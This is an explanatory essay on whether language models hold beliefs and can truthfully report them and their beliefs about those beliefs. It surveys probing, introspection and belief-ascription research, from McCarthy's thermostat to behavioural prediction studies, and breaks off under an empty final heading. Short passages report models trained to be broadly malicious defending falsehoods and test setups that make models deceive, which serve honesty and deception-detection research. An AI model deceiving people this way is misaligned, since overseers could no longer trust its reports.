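# Can AI systems report their own beliefs, and their beliefs about those beliefs?

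## What is a belief report from a language model, and what could make it true?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a given text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and they often make statements about themselves, such as "I believe the answer is 12", "I'm not sure" or "I don't think I know that". A self-report is a system's statement about its own states, and a belief report is a self-report about what the system believes. Developers and users rely on these reports when they decide whether to trust an answer, and safety testers rely on them too.

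A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia will very probably answer "Canberra", and if asked whether it believes that, it will probably say yes. An atlas can confirm the first answer. Checking the second requires answering three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: does the system have a belief to report, does its answer come from that belief, and can it represent and express the belief as a belief, meaning as a state of its own that might be wrong?

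### From text to "I believe"

A model computes with numbers, so software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It also adds information about the token's place in the sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main operations in a layer. The attention step adds information from other tokens to each token's numbers, which is how the model connects "capital" with "Australia". A small feed-forward network then refines each token's numbers separately. Researchers call the numbers the model computes along the way its activations.

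After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the end of the text into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "Canberra" might get 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.02. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token.

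A language model produces sentences about itself the same way it produces sentences about anything else. The same layers generate "I believe it is Canberra" one token at a time, with no separate channel for reporting beliefs.

The "I" in a model's belief report comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. This base model has no fixed voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who has to work out what the characters want and believe in order to continue their story. Developers then give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this stage, called post-training, as teaching the model to play one particular character.

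On this account, "I" refers to the character, and a prompt can change which character that is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) shows the same Google model introducing itself as Gemma, a large language model, and as Lyra Silversong, an archivist. The default character can also describe itself incorrectly. Marks and colleagues quote Claude explaining why humans like sugar by referring to what "our ancestors" needed and how "our bodies" respond, a description that fits the people who wrote the training text but not Claude.

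The account has some experimental support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model on third-person stories about human characters passed those characters' traits to the Assistant. But many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger, and these are hard to see as part of a coherent character the model had already learned.

### Four things in one example

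The Canberra example contains three sentences and one thing that is not a sentence.

| | What it concerns | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Australia | Canberra is the capital |
| "I believe it is Canberra" | The system | The system has a first-order belief, a belief about the world, that Canberra is the capital |
| "I believe that I believe it" | The system's view of itself | The system has a second-order belief, a belief about its own belief |
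| The internal state | Whatever the state carries a claim about; here, Australia | The claim that it carries is true |

A report of a belief can be true even when the belief is false. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes the reasoning of a small model that was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The model called Sydney the capital, wrote that it was "pretty sure" the Opera House was somewhere else, and settled on the suburb of Petersham. The Opera House is in Sydney, but if the model believed it was elsewhere, "pretty sure" may have been an accurate report of that belief.

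Second-order beliefs can be false too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, but she actually trusts her mother. Kate therefore has a false belief about her own attitude. Conversely, it seems possible for a system to carry the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia without having any beliefs about itself.

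The internal state is the hardest of the four to identify. A machine's belief is a state that an observer ascribes to it because the state represents a claim about the world and helps explain what the machine says and does. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed criteria for such ascriptions in 1979, and people still argue about which states qualify. The belief could be a pattern in the activations, or it could be spread over the whole network and detectable only through behaviour.

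Among people, giving an answer is nearly the same as making a first-order report that one believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it sounds absurd. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences. Like people, the models overall rated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than flat contradictions. Acceptance rose when the speaker was only reading the words off a worksheet, by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off.

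A model's fluent use of the word "believe" is weak evidence that it connects its own assertions to a state of its own, even though it may seem to understand what assertion commits a speaker to. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker could say in various situations, and separately which situations a given sentence could come from, and the two sets of answers were inconsistent. In their reasoning traces, models recalled Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it; some named Moore in more than 89% of their traces.

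### When state, report and behaviour disagree

Behaviour gives a second way to look for a belief, if the task makes the model use the claim instead of repeating it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) plants falsehoods, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and then asks for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude. Similarly, if a model plans a weekend in Australia's capital around the Sydney Harbour Bridge, that is evidence against its believing that Canberra is the capital, even if it said so earlier.

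Small models do fail like this. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes an output that correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, then calls it the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with over three million people. Canberra is a mid-sized inland city. The model produced the right word, but it is much less clear whether it believed that Canberra is the capital.

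A model can also hold information that it does not report. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired right answers to a question with wrong ones, and measured a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. If the question is the capital of Australia, and Canberra outscores Melbourne and Perth but not Sydney, the measure is two thirds. They scored answers first by the model's output probabilities and then with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

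This shows that the information is there, but not that the model itself uses it, since the probe learned what to look for from some 2,000 labelled questions.

Role-play gives the reverse case, a report with no matching state. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and archetypes. After training, the model stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its identity. The researchers used probes to score false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1, the training raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When a challenger replied that many experts disagree, the model stood by the claim 14.2% of the time.

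However, what a model says and its internal state can shift together. A different kind of training that makes a model broadly malicious shifted the probe scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The two tests used different statements, so the comparison is rough. Sturgeon and colleagues also concede that their probes may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

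A model can choose the wrong action even when its internal state and its report are both right. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

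Okcu and colleagues measured the problem over 3,194 moves. They decoded from the activations where the model "took itself to be" and calculated how much value its move gave up compared with the best move for that position. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On the moves where every probe read the position correctly, the losses were slightly larger, at 0.514 and 0.288, so a wrong picture of the maze cannot fully explain them. The value estimates are uncertain, though. The researchers inferred them from the model's own choices, and the estimates predicted only 45.2% of new moves made after reasoning, with four directions to choose from.

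A model can learn a task long before it can accurately describe what it is doing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model through training on a decision task and found that accurate self-report emerged much later than the skill, without any training on self-report. Some reports may never become accurate. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding that models' descriptions of their own personalities are stable and human-like but do not match their behaviour.

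### Correct reports and grounded reports

A report can match a model's internal state without giving an observer new information about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) separates accuracy from grounding. A description is accurate if it fits the internal state, and grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model produces it because it learned to do so in training. It would presumably still do so if engineers replaced the transformer with a different design but kept the training data.

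A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still responds to the weight on it, but its reading is always wrong.

Many self-reports are neither accurate nor grounded. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, but human writers do, and its training text contains many descriptions of how they work. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons to discount first-person reports from models. One is that models are trained on such human self-descriptions. The other is that a model speaks as a character, and the same model can play a character that claims an inner life or one that denies having any.

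Comșa and Shanahan accept one kind of report as introspection. With its temperature set low, Gemini described its recent replies as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly guessed from them that the setting was low. (With a high setting, the same prompt gave no accurate report.) The temperature affected the guess by shaping the replies. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, because anyone could read those replies and Lindsey requires the influence to stay inside the model. Lindsey's rule seems better for deciding whether a model has access to its own states, though Gemini's guess is useful under either rule to someone who only wants to know the temperature.

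The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a person who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world and does not inspect her mind. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: from *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*". A model could follow the rule by putting "I believe" in front of whatever it would have answered, as in "I believe it is Canberra". If an experimenter altered the model's activations to favour Sydney, both the answer and the belief report would change to Sydney. The name of the city in the report is therefore grounded, with almost no extra processing. The words "I believe" may not be, because the model might add them in the same way to a firm memory and a wild guess.

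In Jordi Fernández's bypass model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seeing snow gives a person the belief that it is snowing and can also directly give her the belief that she believes it, without the first belief causing the second. If language models work like this, the question about Australia produces both the Canberra state and the report of it, and the report will nearly always be right even though the state did not cause it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* treats such a shared cause as evidence for grounding. Lindsey's definition is stricter. To show that a report meets it, an experimenter would have to change the state alone and check whether the report changes. Lindsey comes close to this with concept injection, adding the activation pattern for a known concept and testing whether the model detects the concept.

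Byrne's rule helps little with the report "I believe that I believe it". A model can keep adding "I believe" to the front of a sentence, and the result will still be grammatical. For the longer sentence to be true, something in the system has to represent the belief about Canberra as well as Canberra itself. Lindsey requires something similar for a report to count as introspective, and concedes that the experiments do not directly show that models meet this requirement. In Lindsey's illustration, someone stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model replies, "I am thinking about love". The reply may be correct even though the model may have represented nothing about its own state before producing the word.

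## When is it right to say that a machine has beliefs?

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it can be correct to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. But a thermostat is about the simplest machine to which anyone has seriously ascribed beliefs, so it is easy to see what the ascription involves, and then to ask what it would involve for a language model.

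According to McCarthy, it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but of little use, because the wiring already explains what it does. McCarthy expected ascriptions to be most useful for systems whose structure people hardly understand. Language models fit that description, even though their developers can read every number in them.

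McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to an engineer who has the complete program and could in principle simulate it without mentioning beliefs. He pointed out that the simulation may be far too slow, the program's current state may be hard to observe, and a fault is often easier to find as a false belief than as a wrong line of code. For example, if a time-sharing system, which divides a computer among many users, won't run someone's job, a technician might guess that it believes the job has just run or that the user has no quota left. The technician can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the code.

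Another example came from McCarthy's house. When it got too hot upstairs, the suspected cause was either an upstairs thermostat that wrongly believed it was cold there or a furnace thermostat that wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat had a false belief. The downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs at once

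To make statements about a machine's beliefs precise, McCarthy wrote B(s,p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. An engineer could write this out for a particular thermostat by pairing the state in which it turns on the heat with the sentence "The room is too cold". The observer chooses the language of these sentences, so the thermostat doesn't need to contain any of them.

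McCarthy called such a pairing a first-order structural definition because it defines belief by the machine's state. A general definition would have the form B(W,M,s,p) and cover every machine M in every world W. McCarthy thought this was impossible but didn't prove it. One difficulty is that a bent metal strip and a digital sensor can both represent that the room is too cold, yet they have no obvious physical state in common on which to base the definition.

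People also ascribe beliefs without a general definition of belief. In his notes *Ascriptionism* (1983), McCarthy described a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand". The child has no rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if...", but saying what the dog thinks explains more of its behaviour than describing what it saw or guessing what it will do next. McCarthy compared this to physicists' use of entropy, which also cannot be observed directly.

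McCarthy proposed a second-order definition that tests candidate ascriptions of belief. The definition, β(W,M,B), is true when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. An account is good if the beliefs it ascribes match our ideas of what M would believe, even if those beliefs are false. The test applies to a whole set of beliefs and defines single beliefs indirectly. M believes p in state s if every reasonably good B ascribes p to M in that state.

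McCarthy compared this to codebreaking. A codebreaker who finds a cipher that turns a long message into sensible text can't prove that it is the only one that would, but two solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short.

A thermostat is so simple that two different sets of beliefs fit its behavior, just as a very short coded message can have two solutions. One set includes beliefs such as "The room is too cold". The other, which McCarthy also considered, includes a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Suppose these are 17 and 20 degrees. It obviously follows that the room is too cold, so both sets include that belief, but only the second includes "It is 17 degrees". If both sets are reasonably good, only the beliefs they share count, so the thermostat believes that the room is too cold but doesn't believe that it is 17 degrees.

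### The criteria and the thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest way to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat is to give it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy listed seven criteria for a good ascription.

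| Criterion | What it asks | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | The set includes obvious consequences of some of its members | Hardly applies, since a thermostat does no reasoning |
| Reasonable change | New beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations, and the set doesn't change too fast | Passes: its beliefs come from the thermometer |
| Consistency | The beliefs contradict one another as little as possible | Passes: it has one of the three at a time |
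| Rational action | The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Passes: it calls for heat when the room is too cold |
| Assertions | The machine believes what it asserts, unless the observer ascribes a goal that involves lying | Doesn't apply: its signals to the furnace are commands |
| Introspective beliefs | The observer may sometimes ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state | Has none |
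| Economy | The set is the smallest and most stable that accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes | Passes: it needs no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo |

It is a little generous to say that the thermostat passes the test of rational action. If it calls for heat because it believes that heat will warm the room, it needs a fourth belief, since none of the three is about what heating does. The observer has to ascribe that belief or explain this part of its behavior by its wiring.

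Economy limits how many beliefs we ascribe to a machine. If B₂ ascribes everything that B₁ does and more, and B₁ accounts for the machine equally well, then B₁ is better. A stone that never changes or acts therefore has no beliefs, because ascribing none accounts for it as well as ascribing some.

McCarthy also imagined cutting the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat can no longer affect the heating, but McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way helps whoever has to fix it. A machine can therefore keep a belief while it is temporarily unable to act on it.

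The criterion about assertions is the hardest to apply to language models, because it treats an assertion as either a belief or part of a lie, and role-play seems to be neither. The Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to speak as historical figures may neither believe in the luminiferous aether nor aim to deceive anyone when it defends the theory. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found the same ambiguity in tests that use fictional scenarios to make models deceive. A model may be trying to create a false belief or only following an instruction to play a deceiver.

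A more radical worry is that models assert nothing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that sentences need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models lack these intentions. By contrast, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that even a model's novel text may inherit its meaning from human writing. McCarthy's criterion covers any sentences that an observer can interpret as assertions, whatever gives them their meaning.

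The same criterion seems to make it too easy to ascribe beliefs about beliefs. A model that outputs "I believe it is Canberra" has made an assertion about its own belief, so the observer should, by default, ascribe a second-order belief to it. But if the model merely puts "I believe" in front of whatever it would have answered, its belief about Canberra explains the answer with or without those words, and the simpler account leaves out the second-order belief. A second-order belief has to explain something more, such as why a program looks up a fact instead of guessing. McCarthy thought that machines in 1979 rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but that programs would need them to reason about what they don't know and where to find it out.

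### Four standards for language models

McCarthy's criteria don't specify where in a machine to look for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some way it marks a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and uses the mark to work out what to output. They have a practical reason for this. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering bets, because someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and alter all of its activations, which nobody can do with a human brain.

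Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A state that is often wrong without affecting the model's performance is not worth calling a belief. But a representation could be accurate by tracking something other than truth, because on any list of settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones that most Westerners believe or that anyone can verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that picked out true sentences well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing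 would achieve.

Coherence requires a model to mark sentences consistently. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. If the representation covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also cover the two joined by "and". This requirement excludes states that track a sentence's wording instead of what it claims. It doesn't exclude a state that marks what most Westerners believe, which can be just as coherent as one that marks truth.

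Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is largely for the researchers' benefit. A model that used a different code for each topic might still track the truth well, but nobody could use what they had learned on one topic to read its beliefs on another.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found signs that models separate true from false differently for affirmative and negated statements about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work that found two patterns, one that carries over to new topics and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

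The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. This excludes information that a probe can read but the model ignores, which the probes of Gekhman and colleagues did not rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. No comprehensive test exists, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they will say different things.

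These standards overlap with McCarthy's on consistency and on guiding action, but differ on truth. McCarthy allows a good ascription to consist of false beliefs, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein start from true ones, because true beliefs would explain why models perform well. They hope to extend the method to systematic errors later. They also leave out much of McCarthy's list, including any standard for how beliefs should change over time, and they don't rely on the model's goals, since it isn't clear that the model has preferences.

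The thermostat does badly by the newer standards. Its state is accurate and guides what it does, but the thermostat can't combine "too cold" with any other claim, and its state covers only one subject. For a language model, the important difference between the two views is how far its statements count as evidence of its beliefs. McCarthy counts a model's assertions among its beliefs unless there is reason to suspect a lie. A representation that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could show that the model doesn't believe what it says.

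### Is behaviour enough?

According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) traces this approach through the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett called it taking the "intentional stance". The best argument for it is that people have always explained and predicted one another by means of beliefs, with almost no access to anyone's brain. If that is enough to justify ascribing beliefs to people, it seems enough to justify ascribing them to a machine whose behaviour can be explained and predicted in the same way.

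Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, applied this approach to models using only their answers. They counted a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked directly, a rule close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. They then checked whether models that accept "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accept "Blackbirds have wings". Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent, and there was no clear trend across the others. Ward and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions give a narrow view of what a model believes.

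Yes-or-no answers also hide how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's degree of belief from its output probabilities. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing:

degree of belief in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

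For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and the rest to evasive answers, its degree of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The formula measures only the belief the model reveals, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

An old objection to relying on behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It would behave as if it had beliefs, but few people would say that it has any. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models aren't like this, because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only so much. This defence relies on how the models work inside, so it implies that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine has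 beliefs.

Two interpretations can also fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't fall for it, that suggests a habit. Researchers can test a model similarly by varying its prompt, but Smith and colleagues warn that for current models the evidence may not show which interpretation is right. They also found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across two conversations hasn't necessarily lied in one of them.

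McCarthy didn't expect that very different sets of beliefs could be ascribed equally well to any system of practical interest. That expectation is harder to defend for a chatbot whose answers change with the prompt. Chalmers suggests deciding question by question whether a model has a belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time probably has a false belief, while one whose answer depends on the prompt may have no stable belief, or may have a belief only relative to a context, as people sometimes do.

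### Does a belief need its own internal state?

Representationalists hold that a system believes a claim only if it has an internal state that represents the claim and helps produce its behaviour in the right way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. This view is appealing because it explains behaviour as well as predicting it. It also gives researchers internal states to check when they don't trust what a model says.

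An experiment with the board game Othello shows what a belief-like state in a machine could be like. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves, and used probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. Changing the activations to those for a white tile made the network choose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers distinguishes the information that a state carries, which depends on what causes it, from its use, which depends on what it causes. The Othello network's activations carry information about the board, and the network uses them to choose moves.

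Another experiment that Chalmers discusses is less convincing. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state affects what the model does, but it lacks the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require.

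Friedman and Duede object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for some purpose. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial and argue accordingly without believing it. Acceptance can meet much the same standards as belief, since it can guide behaviour, be fairly consistent and cover many subjects. But it varies with the situation and the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many different settings and use internal methods as support.

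The role-play experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests a partial reply. A model that stays in character while its probe scores barely move seems to accept claims without believing them, and the researchers needed a probe to show this. But a probe can distinguish acceptance from belief only when the model doesn't also represent the accepted claims as true. When it does, the probe will give the same reading for both, and Friedman and Duede are right that only changes of context can separate them.

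Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because, in 2024, they saw models as doing little more than producing text. Some models now work as agents, which gives researchers much more behaviour to observe and a stronger case for studying it.

### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues consider an argument that a model's internal states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world and guide its output. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas people who imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant haven't made a mistake. A base model's states serve only to help it predict text, so a simpler but false picture of the world wouldn't be defective if it predicted the text better. According to the argument, these states aren't beliefs because they should be judged by how well they help predict text, not by whether they are true.

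A common reply is that predicting text well may require tracking the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and produced minds that track the truth at least some of the time. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that models can only predict tokens from the fact that they were trained to do so. Both points are sound, but they answer a cruder objection than the one raised by Hofweber and colleagues, who already grant that a base model could contain an accurate picture of the world and ask whether a false picture would count as defective.

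The comparison with evolution may help here too. Natural selection would favor a comforting falsehood that led people to have more children, but it would still be a defective belief. So either the standard for judging a state doesn't come from the process that shaped it, or truth can become the standard because it usually serves some other end. In either case, a base model could have beliefs too.

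Hofweber and colleagues give a different reply, based on post-training. When human raters reward truthful answers and training adjusts the model accordingly, truthfulness becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. A camera that connects a model to its surroundings might have the same effect, and so might training text that developers selected for being true. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, but that models with one of these links to truth might well have them. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, since raters can only reward what they themselves believe is true.

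Oddly, this means that two models could be in the same state and behave identically, yet only one would have beliefs, because of how developers had trained it. McCarthy's criteria don't include a machine's history, and someone who only wants to predict or repair the model doesn't need to know it either. That history matters more to someone who wants to know whether a false answer is a mistake by the model's own standard or only by ours.

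### Setting the word aside

Part of the dispute is about the word "belief". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) judges belief ascriptions by how well they predict what a model does, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the model believes anything. Schwitzgebel has proposed the term "belief*" for a state that affects what a system says and does as a belief would, whether or not the system is conscious.

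Chalmers proposes something similar, which he calls generalized propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a relation to a claim, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. The generalized kind doesn't require a mind, so a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it literally believes or wants anything. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that arguments over which is the real one are therefore at least partly about words.

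Researchers who avoid the word "belief" still have to identify which claim a system represents and what attitude it takes towards that claim. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the claim, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or have one as its goal. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

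Such a log would give evidence of first-order beliefs without relying on the system's self-reports. But the entry about the queen wouldn't show that the chess program has any view of its own judgment. That would take another entry, about the judgment itself. Chalmers expects the work to take decades, and says that no broad and reliable method exists yet even for the simpler entries.

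## Do ascribed beliefs predict what a model does, and whose beliefs are they?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether ascribing beliefs to language models is useful in McCarthy's sense, meaning that it helps people predict what the models do. They asked each model many questions about the same case, inferred from some of the answers how strongly the model believed something, and checked whether that degree of belief predicted its other answers.

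In one case, a 70-year-old man reports no diabetes or high blood pressure but may have chronic kidney disease. A model can estimate the probability that he has it, decide whether to screen him, or decide whether to bet on it. If the model has a belief about whether he has the disease, that belief should show in all three answers.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The cases came from three domains, with 500 cases in each.

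| Domain | What the model reads | The unknown | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has the disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles | The game so far, as one player saw it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | The materials of an experiment with two conditions | Whether condition A gives a higher average result than B | Which condition to study next |

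The model got 16 prompts for each case. In three, it had to estimate how likely the unknown was, once as a number and twice by multiple choice. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain request for a decision, and the other 12 added terms in one of three ways. For example, a prompt could include an instruction to screen the man if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, a statement that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or a bet that wins 2 points if he is ill and loses 1 if he isn't. Under all three, someone who only cares about the average result should screen the man or take the bet when the probability is above one third.

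Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. They can't observe it, so they estimate it from the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

logit Pr(yes to prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so it rises as p rises. The constant αⱼ sets the model's baseline tendency to answer yes to prompt j, and βⱼ sets how strongly its choice depends on z. The prompt that asks for a numerical probability has its own equation, in which the answers scatter around z, and this ties z to the scale of the model's numerical answers.

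Because βⱼ is positive, the chance of a yes has to rise with z. A belief should affect a choice this way, since the likelier the man is to be ill, the more reason there is to screen him. Without this rule the test would also be trivial, because z could be a code, with 0.51 standing for "screen but don't bet" and 0.52 for "bet but don't screen", and one number could reproduce any pattern of answers.

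Smolin and Wilder fitted these equations on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

### How well the number predicts

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60 to 90%. Across the nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, more capable models generally scored higher. As z rose, the weakest models became only slightly more likely to answer yes, with a lot of noise, while the strongest came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value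 of z.

One hidden number per case also seems to be enough. Smolin and Wilder tried using two, and separately tried letting the choices follow a more flexible rising curve, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

In a harder test, they left out one kind of prompt or one domain when fitting the equations, then predicted the answers there. They might fit on thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or fit on patients and Werewolf games and then predict forecasts of experiments. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the prompt and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models got much worse. For strong models, this test gives better evidence of belief than the first, because a predictor that had learned only how a model tends to answer each kind of prompt would fail here.

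Observers may not need all 16 prompts either. For the best models, predicting from the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the full set of other answers gave.

Part of this consistency may come from written reasoning. Every prompt tells the model to reason before it answers, so a strong model can write down an estimate and then apply the terms to it. The belief would still predict what the model does, but the model would connect the belief to its decision partly in the text.

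### A stated 60% and a refused bet

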